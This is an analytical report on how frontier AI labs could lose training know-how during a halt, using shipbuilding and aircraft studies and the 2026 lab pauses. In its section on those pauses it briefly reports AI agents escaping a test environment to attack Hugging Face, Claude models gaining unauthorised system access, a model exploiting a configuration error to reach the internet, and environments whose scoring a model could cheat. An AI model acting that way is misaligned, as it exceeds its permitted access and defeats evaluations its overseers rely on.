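Britain's Astute submarines show what can happen when designers run out of work. Engineers did most of the design work on the previous class, Vanguard, in the 1980s. The Ministry of Defence did not sign the contract for the first three Astute boats until 1997, and by then the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had lost much of its workforce. The long gap was in design rather than construction, as the yard was still building Vanguard boats and delivered the last one in 1999.

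HMS *Astute* entered service in 2010, nearly five years late, and the programme ran far over budget. *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (Schank et al., 2011), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines what went wrong. Experienced designers had retired or moved on during the gap between submarine programmes, and too few remained to train their successors. The yard was also adopting three-dimensional computer design tools that it had never used for a whole submarine, so its staff had to relearn the work while learning the software.

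The government had created further problems by cutting the ministry's technical staff and handing the contractor responsibilities that the ministry used to keep. The winning company, GEC-Marconi, had bought the yard only two years earlier and had never managed the design of a nuclear submarine. Both sides underestimated the difficulty and agreed a price before they understood the design well. Construction then began while much of the detailed design was unfinished, which led to rework.

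In 2003 BAE Systems, which had taken over the yard, brought in experienced designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. They helped the British staff use the design software and plan construction. Electric Boat could help because it had recently designed the US Navy's Virginia class and was still in practice. After a general halt, no AI lab would still be in practice to help the others in this way.

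RAND did not estimate how much of the five-year delay came from lost skill. The contract, the new software and the ministry's cuts could each have delayed the project even if every Vanguard designer had stayed. But some of those causes were also forms of forgetting, since a customer with enough experienced engineers of its own might have noticed that the price and schedule were unrealistic. The yard also kept building submarines for much of the gap, so building them evidently did not preserve the ability to design them.

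In *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), RAND advised the United States to keep a core of designers employed through a coming gap, even when there was too little work to justify their numbers. Rebuilding from too small a group would take longer because the remaining experts could train only so many newcomers at a time. The factory formula leaves out this limit because it assumes that a production line starts relearning at full speed on the day it reopens.

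### Which evidence fits an AI lab

A lab probably forgets more slowly than Lockheed's L-1011 figures imply. Much of what an assembly worker learns is physical, such as how to fit a stiff part into an awkward space, whereas a lab's scripts and settings can survive unchanged. In Anderlohr's terms, a lab should lose less of its methods and tooling than a factory does, as long as the old software still runs.

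The way an industry learns also affects how well its knowledge lasts. Benkard contrasts aircraft with chemical processing and semiconductors, where engineers learn mainly by analysing output and adjusting the process. Once they have found a better temperature or timing, the plant can keep using it after they leave. A tuned learning rate or data mixture lasts in the same way. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in aircraft production, shipbuilding and service franchises. All three relied heavily on labour and on what individual workers learned, and their staff changed jobs often. Frontier training differs in that AI labs spend far more on chips than on labour, though their staff turnover may well be high.

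Other differences suggest that a lab would forget more. A large factory repeats many of its tasks on every plane, while a lab may attempt only a few full-scale training runs a year. Few people get to practise on such runs, and a restarting team needs thousands of chips to gain that experience. Benkard calculates that building a single model of the L-1011 at 40 planes a year instead of 20 would have cut average labour by 13% for the same total number of planes. This gives some support to Hugging Face's impression that teams learn faster when they train more often.

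Lockheed also made few changes to its process once production began. Managers told Benkard they avoided even intended improvements because these upset workers' routines. AI labs replace their designs, chips and software all the time, so some of their old experience would lose its value even if everyone remembered it perfectly. The L-1011 offers a hint of how much, since 30% of the experience failed to carry over to a shorter version of the same plane. This would matter less for a lab that wanted only to match its former model, unless it had to use new chips.

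Labour hours are also a poor guide to delay. If preparing a run takes 36% more engineering work, a lab might add staff and lose little time, or it might find that only three people can do the critical part. Mistakes matter more in training than on an assembly line, where a badly fitted part adds hours to one plane. SmolLM3's seed bug spoiled a trillion tokens of training, but the fix will keep working without anyone practising it. A lab's recovery time is therefore likely to vary much more between cases than a smooth learning curve suggests.

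Submarine design resembles frontier training in more of these respects. Both involve a few large projects in which specialists make interdependent choices and discover some errors only after spending a lot of money. Both also depend on senior people who remember why an earlier team rejected an option. Astute is therefore a better warning than the Liberty ships about what happens when a group with too few veterans takes on a large new design.

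But a lab's delay would probably be shorter than five years. Submarine designers may wait a decade to see their boat at sea, while an AI team can test many of its choices on small models within days and learn from a full run within months. Software engineers can also copy a working design, which the Barrow yard could not do with a new hull. The Astute case suggests that a lab should worry most about losing the people who decide what to build and judge whether it is going well, because neither its archives nor a few small practice runs could fully replace them.

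## How training knowledge is lost inside AI labs

A lab that stops training can lose know-how in four ways. People leave, and those who stay get out of practice. Code stops working as drivers, software libraries and clusters change. New chips and methods make some old knowledge useless. In the factory studies, these losses mostly appeared as a single rise in labour hours, but they happen at different speeds and need different remedies.

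A lab that stops training forgets some of what it knew, but some of its knowledge also becomes obsolete, as it would have if the lab had kept training. Suppose two labs each know 100 useful things when one of them stops. Over the next two years, new chips and methods make 50 of these obsolete for both labs. The idle lab also forgets 20 of the other 50, while the active lab forgets nothing and learns 60 new things. The idle lab ends up with 30 and the active lab with 110. Compared with its own past, the idle lab has lost 70 things, but it forgot only 20 of them. The gap between the two labs is 80 things, 60 of which the idle lab never had a chance to learn. If every lab stopped together, new methods would probably arrive more slowly and less of the old knowledge would become obsolete.

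### When people leave

How much knowledge a lab loses when an engineer leaves depends on how many colleagues know the same things. If each engineer has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, then over two years the lab has about a 28% chance of losing something that only one engineer knows. The chance falls to about 2% if three engineers know it and decide independently whether to leave.

At a research lab, many things may be known to only one or two people. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, describes a lab of 500 people with about 300 research projects for him to rank. That is fewer than two people per project, although one person can work on several. A lab can slow the loss of knowledge by having people share work and by paying them to stay. A general halt to frontier training would end the "constant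 recruiting raids" mentioned in the interview's introduction, since no rival would be hiring people to train frontier models, but it would also take away the work that many staff joined to do.

People don't always leave independently or at a steady rate, so a plan based on past departures can badly underestimate future ones. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* counts ten of twelve co-founders gone from Musk's AI company three years after its launch in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*, six of them left between January and March 2026, and only Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen remained alongside Musk. The founding team therefore shrank by roughly 10% to 15% a year until the end of 2025, then lost three-quarters of its remaining members within about three months.

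SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI in February. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that in March he said xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Fortune (2026) adds that he compared this to an earlier process at Tesla, his car company. Blaming the original construction rather than the departures suited Musk, who had just lost most of his founding team. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with Grok 3's place near the top of public rankings a year earlier. But if he was right, some of what the founders knew concerned systems that the company was about to discard, so losing that knowledge mattered less.

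Musk admitted that Grok was behind its rivals at coding and aimed to close the gap by mid-2026. The Decoder reports that xAI hired two senior executives from Cursor, an AI coding start-up, to help. A strong later model would show that a lab can recover from losing most of its founders if it keeps its chips and can hire from companies that are still doing this work. But xAI changed its owner and much of its staff at about the same time, so no later model could show how much knowledge the founders took with them.

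### When people stop practising

Engineers who stay at a lab may still lose their feel for a live training run when they move to other work. Reassignments at Anthropic in 2026 give a weak hint of how quickly this happens. In early April the company made security its main priority. It redirected roughly 150 product engineers and rotated some researchers out of pre-training and reinforcement learning (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic mentions no difficulty on their return, but it was not trying to measure lost skill, and anyone who had become rusty could ask colleagues who had presumably kept the runs going.

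Small training runs would slow this loss, and so might drills in which engineers read the logs of an old loss spike and, without knowing what happened next, decide whether to rewind the run. Neither would fully replace a large run. Engineers can also lose practice in a busy lab if AI systems take over their work.

Some observers think this kind of loss happened at OpenAI without any halt. They claim that its pre-training weakened while it concentrated on reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. If they are right, the case would closely resemble an idle period, since the company kept its money and chips throughout. The claim is plausible in principle because, under the formula economists use for factories, a team that permanently halves its number of large runs eventually has half its former stock of experience, even if nobody leaves.

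The interviews with Chen support the claim only indirectly. Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) covers why reasoning became one of OpenAI's biggest bets and why pre-training is "not dead". This fits a change of priorities, but defending pre-training as a method doesn't show that Chen's team had become worse at it. The earlier interview took place a couple of days after Google released Gemini 3, and part of it, according to Core Memory, dealt with how OpenAI planned to counter the new model. Strong competition from Google doesn't show that OpenAI had forgotten anything either.

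Even if a research leader admitted that pre-training had slipped, the reason could be that people had lost skill, that he had given them too few chips, or that a rival had improved faster. Outside analysts have a harder time identifying the cause because they mostly see finished products. A lab that decides reinforcement learning offers more improvement for the same money may release fewer newly pre-trained models without losing any skill at making them. Stronger evidence of lost skill would be an old recipe that gave worse results when the team ran it again, or a log of mistakes that an earlier team had known how to avoid, but those records would have to come from OpenAI.

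### When code stops working

A training program can fail even though nobody has changed it. Even Microsoft AI's deterministic runs may give slightly different numbers after an upgrade to the system software or the low-level GPU code, so the company keeps a history of the changes it expected. A lab that returned to a program after two years would face all the changes from that period at once. The new loss curve would not exactly match the old one, and an engineer would have to decide whether the difference came from harmless rounding or a bug.

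Other companies' software can also determine a model's settings. Under Microsoft AI's usual rule, the data that its final model sends to the experts would have been 3,328 numbers wide. The company used 3,072 because DeepEP, the communication library, accepted only multiples of 512. A later team that found 3,072 in a settings file without the reason might keep it after DeepEP had dropped the restriction, or might return to the usual rule and find that the run would not start.

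Code breaks when something it depends on changes, so it doesn't break at a steady monthly rate. At OpenAI in 2026, code broke within weeks. In July, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's engineers then removed shared services that might be vulnerable and isolated the riskier programs from the internet. In mid-August, many training and evaluation jobs for Astra, OpenAI's next model, were still waiting for engineers to move them to the new environment. The people who had written those jobs could still explain them, but after two years of similar changes, some of those people would have left.

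An idle lab could slow this loss by storing its software together with the machines it ran on, but the machines would wear out and the software would miss security fixes. If the terms of the halt allowed it, the lab could instead train a tiny model every week with the current software, which would be cheaper. It would then discover each break while somebody still remembered how the code was supposed to work.

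Unlike archived code, code at an active lab can also deteriorate because engineers keep changing it. Anthropic found that a fraction of its reinforcement-learning runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which the company avoids because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The engineers traced the fault to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

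### When chips and methods move on

Training knowledge can become obsolete even in a lab that never stops training, as happened when Microsoft AI changed chips. It trained its early prototypes on H100s and its first large model on GB200s, using 64 of the 72 chips in each GB200 rack and keeping the rest as spares. MFU began at 18%, and the engineers made four main improvements.

| What slowed the run | What the engineers changed | Gain in speed |
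|---|---|---|
| Communication between racks | Let the network read and write GPU memory directly | About 1.1 times |
| Attention code that was slow in deterministic mode | Wrote their own version | 1.06 times |
| Recalculating results to save memory | Split the gradients across GPUs, which freed memory | 1.03 times |
| Preparing tokens for the experts, with code that used 10% of the available memory bandwidth | Rewrote the code to use about 80% | 1.03 times |

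Together these gains made training 1.24 times as fast, which raised MFU from 18% to 22%. The company left the H100 prototypes out of its MFU comparison, so the 18% is only a starting point and doesn't show that MFU had fallen. The new model was also deeper and narrower than earlier versions, so the chips were only part of the change. The full list of more than twenty optimisations covers four generations of the model, and many dealt with later designs.

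One of the four improvements, the engineers' own attention code, soon became obsolete. They had written it because the public version, FlashAttention-2, was inefficient on GB200s in deterministic mode and FlashAttention-4 was not yet available. By the fourth generation they could use FlashAttention-4, which gave a gain of 1.14 times over their own code. A lab that had been idle in the meantime could have downloaded FlashAttention-4 without writing the code it replaced. Some of the experience an idle lab misses would therefore soon have been of no use to it.

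Other lessons still applied, but engineers had to find new ways to apply them. The fifth generation was so large that the engineers at first had to split the parameters as well as the gradients across GPUs, and the extra communication slowed the run. They knew the earlier arrangement was faster, and returned to it by moving some intermediate results into the servers' ordinary memory. An engineer returning from a long break might remember the aim but still have to work out how to achieve it on a new system.

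The model designs improved too. Microsoft AI estimates that the second-generation design would have needed 69% more computation than the fourth to reach the same loss. A lab that had stopped at the second generation would have fallen behind by that amount even if it had forgotten nothing.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training in 2026, mainly for safety reasons. These pauses are the nearest thing to a real test of an idle period at a frontier lab. Anthropic's April freeze gave its engineers time to rebuild the software behind its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules that a model practises on. In August the company described another pause, which followed its discovery that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date when the company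 restarted the large run it had held back after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used for reinforcement learning | Roughly a month | Faulty environments returned once their owners had fixed them |
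| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The large run, though some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning by 31 August |
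| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Both, on 1 October |

None of these pauses was a complete halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that neither company fully paused. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, around the time it described its summer pause, but the commentary suggests that the model had probably finished training well before. If so, its release does not show how quickly the company's training recovered.

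Some delays did last longer than the pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in early August that the release could slip, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI also said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring systems need about 20% as much computing power as running the models they monitor. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's new safety requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI attributes these delays to safety work and stricter rules, which would have taken time even if no engineering knowledge had been lost.

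OpenAI could restart quickly once it decided to. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. Anthropic improved its training environments during its freeze. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and scoring rules that a model could cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs. An idle lab could spend its first months on similar repairs, while the people who built its systems are still there.

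Two weeks is too short to reveal much forgetting, even if forgetting is fast. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained 96% of its experience each month. On the traditional learning curve, that rate would raise the labour needed after a two-week break by less than 1%. Retention of 75%, the earlier and disputed estimate for the Liberty ships, would raise it by about 5%. OpenAI would have struggled to notice either increase while rebuilding its security systems. After two years, the same rates would leave 38% and 0.1% of the original experience, so the short pauses don't show whether a long one would cause a partial loss or a nearly total one.

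The pauses were also probably too short for departures to matter. If 15% of engineers leave each year, a team of 100 loses fewer than one person in two weeks and 28 in two years. The engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew training would resume, and many spent the pauses working on the systems they would soon use again. A halt with no end date would give engineers more reason to look for other jobs and companies more reason to put their chips to other uses.

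## How far AI systems can supply the missing knowledge

Unlike an idle shipyard, an idle AI lab could get help from its own products. A trained model's parameters, often called its weights, are stored in a file that anyone with suitable chips can run. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive. The file would still work after the lab's engineers had left or got out of practice. How much it would help depends on how much training know-how the weights contain.

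### How know-how gets into a model

Much of what AI systems can supply comes from the papers, code and online discussions in their pre-training data, so a recent model can probably explain z-loss or write out the formula for QK-Clip. But the model has the same gaps as its sources. If every published circuit diagram left out the length of the wire, a model trained on all of them would be no more able to build Collins's laser than the physicists were. A model also lacks any information published after its developers collected the data.

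A lab can train a model on the lab's own code and logs, or let the model search them while it works. These records contain details that papers leave out, such as failed ablations and when engineers chose to rewind a run. A model might even work out from them what the engineers could not explain.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had collected conversations in which a child made a mistake, with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. They had also interviewed expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step method. Cho and colleagues showed examples of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to describe how the experts decided what to write. They then gave different groups of novices GPT-4o's description,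 the experts' own method or no guidance, with 85 to 99 people in each group. Novices who received GPT-4o's description came closer to the experts' scores than those who received the experts' own method.

That is encouraging for a lab whose veterans can't explain how they judge a loss spike, but the result may not carry over. GPT-4o mainly captured how experts worded their replies. It also did the scoring, although experienced tutors rated a sample as a check. To use the same method, a lab would need records of what the engineer saw, what she decided and how the run turned out for many spikes. K2-Horizon had hundreds of spikes, so some teams have enough cases, but they have to record the decisions before the work stops.

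Reinforcement learning can also teach a model, through practice, skills that nobody has described. A developer could have it repair broken training scripts or speed up small runs. This works best when each attempt takes little compute. Microsoft AI's three-week pre-training run used about 4 million chip-hours, enough for half a million exercises that each use one chip for eight hours. A model can therefore practice extensively on small runs but hardly at all on faults that appear only at full scale.

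### Recalling, diagnosing and choosing

When the training loss spikes, a model that only recalls remedies can suggest gradient clipping, a lower learning rate or a return to an earlier checkpoint. To diagnose the fault, it has to check the logs and machines to see whether the spike came from a bad chip, a software bug or overloaded experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Someone must then choose what to try next, often before the cause is certain.

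Models are now good at following recorded recipes. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Working from an idle lab's archive would be a similar task, but larger, and the software might no longer run.

Anthropic also reports that Claude diagnosed a fault after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work normally takes two or three days.

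The company chose that example, and the fault suited an AI agent because the crashes were obvious and easy to repeat. SmolLM3's seed bug caused no crashes. Hugging Face's engineers traced it through ordinary comparisons, so an agent might well have done the same if asked, but somebody first had to sense that the model should have been doing better.

Choosing the next step is harder to test, because nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out. Anthropic searched real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It picked Claude Opus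 4.5, from November 2025, 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

These were all moments when people had chosen badly, so the test favours the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were an even mix of the two kinds, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would beat her 42% of the time. She can't hand over only her bad decisions, because she doesn't know in advance which ones will be bad.

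The pattern fits what AI researchers said two years earlier in interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged in May 2026, measured in lines that reach production, up from low single digits before February 2025. It considers the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and ordinary software generates some of the rest. But a line count doesn't show who decided what the code should do. The fix for SmolLM3's seed bug, for example, was a couple of lines long and would barely affect the count.

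The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, of the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, argues that if coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double output. For output to rise eightfold, coding must have taken at least seven-eighths of the time. Otherwise, engineers must be writing more code for each idea, and the extra code is probably worth less. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

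Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. Microsoft AI's first large run on GB200s had much less room for improvement. It began with an MFU of 18%, so even perfect use of the chips would have made the same calculation only 5.6 times as fast. The engineers' main improvements made it 1.24 times as fast.

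For a broader measure, Anthropic borrowed a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and development, including watching training runs and keeping clusters healthy. The table applies the scale to a loss spike, using invented examples.

| Level | Role of AI | What it might mean when the loss spikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The engineer works alone |
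| 1 | Occasional convenience | She asks a model to explain z-loss |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task | The model plots the logs, and she looks for the cause |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | The model tests the causes that she lists |
| 4 | Leads from a general request | The model finds the cause and proposes a rewind, which she approves |
| 5 | Works with little or no human involvement | The model notices the spike and repairs the run by itself |

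Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index based on this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. These records may miss some human judgement, since an engineer might write down what she asked Claude to do but not how she knew the answer was wrong. The overall percentage could also hide large differences between tasks. For example, AI might lead most of the coding but hardly any of the decisions about live runs.

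OpenAI made a comparable claim in September 2026, when it said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

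### Whole projects and outside checks

An agent that does well on separate tasks may still fail at a project, where it has to decide which tasks are worth doing. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

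METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours and Mythos Preview at least 16, near the limit of what METR could measure. Epoch AI argues that the tasks behind such figures leave out much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects in a huge codebase with no clear standard of success. None of these tests put an agent in sole charge of a frontier-scale training run.

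For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

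Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly helping researchers and did little work fully independently. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on staff impressions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic judged Opus 4.6's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees, and METR (2026) objected to the survey's size and framing.

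The assessment is the best outside evidence so far, but readers can't check most of it. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

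Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing exactly what drove the speed-up might give other companies "a roadmap". If he is right, some of the most valuable know-how at a frontier lab is easy to write down. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

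### When juniors stop learning

Stored models could preserve know-how while making people less likely to acquire it. Anthropic says its new employees start with tasks someone else has specified, then learn to design their own approach, and eventually decide which problems deserve attention. Claude is strongest at the specified tasks. If it does all of them, new engineers lose the work their seniors learned from.

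They may also spend less time with those seniors. One Anthropic employee recalled that colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as help with a script, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". The laser builders learned about the short wire through visits and conversations of that kind.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) uses an economic model to show how automation could slow learning even if no junior loses a job. In the model, each person starts as a novice working for one expert, acquires that expert's skill, and then works as an expert. Novices accept lower pay to work for better experts, but they cannot work for less than zero pay or borrow against their future earnings. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places.

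If machines take over more of the routine work, output rises at once, but each project needs fewer novices. The others move to less skilled experts, who can now afford to run their own projects. For example, if six novices work for an expert with a skill of 100 and six for one with a skill of 60, their average skill will be 80 when they become experts. If automation halves the number of novices per project, six of them might move to experts with skills of 50 and 40, three to each. All 12 would still have jobs, but their average skill would be only 62.5. The best experts have too little reason to prevent this, because novices can't pay them to keep the training places.

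Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts time. If the best expert in the example could run three projects with three novices each, she would train nine people instead of six. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI better fits a loss of good training places, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence of novices moving between experts.

The model describes a whole economy over generations, so it can't predict what one lab would lose in two years. It also assumes that novices learn only from people, whereas a junior engineer might learn a good deal by questioning an AI system that can search the lab's old logs. But help from AI can weaken learning. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, in which those who had help from AI understood it less well afterward than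 those who didn't.

Experienced people may lose skill too. Chuma and colleagues also cite a study of doctors who had used AI for a few months to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found fewer growths than they had before they started using it. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". A lab that automates much of its training work before a halt could therefore begin the halt with fewer people able to do that work unaided.

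### What a halted lab could still run

The halt's effect on such a lab would depend heavily on whether the lab could keep using its strongest models. An agreement could ban training but let labs run existing models, or it could restrict both, as OpenAI's September pause did. On METR's central estimates, a lab in Anthropic's position that lost its AI help would slow from about twice its old pace to about 1.2 times that pace, assuming its staff could still do the work they had handed over to AI.

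A ban on using AI systems might not stop a party already willing to break the agreement. Anyone can download a strong open model, and running one takes far fewer chips than training it. The cheater's assistant would be somewhat weaker, and the cheater would lack a leading lab's private logs unless it was such a lab itself, but it would still have more to start from than published papers.

Permission to run a model is also less useful if the model's training data doesn't cover the hardware. The data for a model trained before a two-year halt would include nothing about chips released since. An agent could read the new manuals in minutes and run diagnostic tests day and night, so it might learn a new cluster faster than people could. But it would need access to the cluster, because manuals don't list faults that nobody had met when they were written, such as the PCIe failures that surprised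 Meta. Updating the model with what the lab had learned would require more training, which the halt might forbid.

The stored model would be most useful on the chips covered in its training, if the lab had kept them in working order. On new chips, the engineers would first have to get the software that runs the model working. They would have to do that without a model's help unless they had kept some old machines to run the stored model on or could use another model.

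## How long a rebuild would take after an idle period

A lab restarting after an idle period needs chips, electricity, staff and working software. It can prepare some of these at the same time, so how long lost know-how delays it depends on what else it is waiting for. Nobody has measured the whole process. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how long a group would need to build a data centre, or to reach a given level of AI capability, from different starting points. Any estimate has to start from assumptions, and is mainly useful for showing which of them affect the result.

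A lab that kept its old model's weights could run that model on the day it restarted. The useful measure of its rebuild is the time until it could train an equally good model again, because it needs that ability to train better ones.

### Which steps can overlap

Chips and power can take the longest to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year and that building a data centre for hundreds of thousands of them takes one to two years. But xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for the largest sites, which draw a gigawatt of power.

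The rebuild timeline in the table includes 18 months for a new data centre, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range. The other durations are invented.

| Step | Months | What the lab needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | 18 for a new data centre, 0 if the lab kept its own | Nothing |
| Commissioning the cluster | 2 | Chips and power |
| Hiring staff | 4 | Nothing |
| Repairing the software | 4 | Staff |
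| Trial runs | 5 | Software and some rented chips |
| Main run | 3 | Cluster and trial results |
| Reinforcement learning and final evaluation | 3 | A pre-trained model |

The lab that has to build a data centre has its team ready after 13 months, but its cluster takes 20 months, so it finishes in month 26. The lab that kept its data centre has a working cluster after two months but has to wait for its team, and it finishes in month 19.

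Suppose lost know-how adds five months to the software repairs and trial runs. The lab with the new data centre still finishes in month 26, because its team had seven months to spare. The other lab finishes in month 24 instead of 19. If the first lab could build as fast as xAI, its cluster would be ready after about six months, and the lab would also have to wait for its team. Lost know-how therefore matters most when chips are already in place or construction is very fast.

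Engineers can relearn some skills only on the full cluster, however long they have had to prepare. If they abandon a main run after three months and start again, both labs finish three months later. A main run can take from weeks to most of a year. Microsoft AI's took about three weeks, but Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth starting, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

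### A worked estimate

One way to estimate the loss is Anderlohr's method for pricing production breaks, which divides a factory's learning into five parts. The illustration below, which is not a forecast, assumes that the lab's first build took 24 months, within the range of roughly 12 to 32 months that new labs took to release a competitive model. It weights the five parts equally, and the percentages are guesses.

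| Part | Meaning in an AI lab | Loss if the team stays together for one year | Loss if the team disperses for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Engineers who run and repair training | 10% | 60% |
| Supervisors | Researchers who decide what to try and when to stop | 10% | 70% |
| Continuity | How the teams, machines and stages fit together | 50% | 100% |
| Methods | Recipes, notes and logs | 10% | 40% |
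| Tooling | Software, data and tests that are ready to run | 20% | 90% |
| Average loss | | 20% | 72% |
| Share of 24 months | | 4.8 months | 17.3 months |

A team that stays at the lab loses little skill in a year. It mostly loses continuity, because the lab will have reassigned its chips and people. After five years apart, a team has to rebuild its organisation from nothing. Its written methods survive best, but some describe chips and software the lab can no longer get.

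These figures are too pessimistic because they treat all 24 months of the first build as learning. Suppose six of those months went on the main run, reinforcement learning and evaluation, which even a team that had forgotten nothing would need to repeat. The other 18 months were learning. The team that stayed together would then take 6 + 0.2 × 18, or about 10 months, including 3.6 months of relearning. The dispersed team would take 6 + 0.72 × 18, or about 19 months, including 13 months of relearning. Several new labs also spent much of their first builds waiting for chips, and that time shouldn't be counted as learning either.

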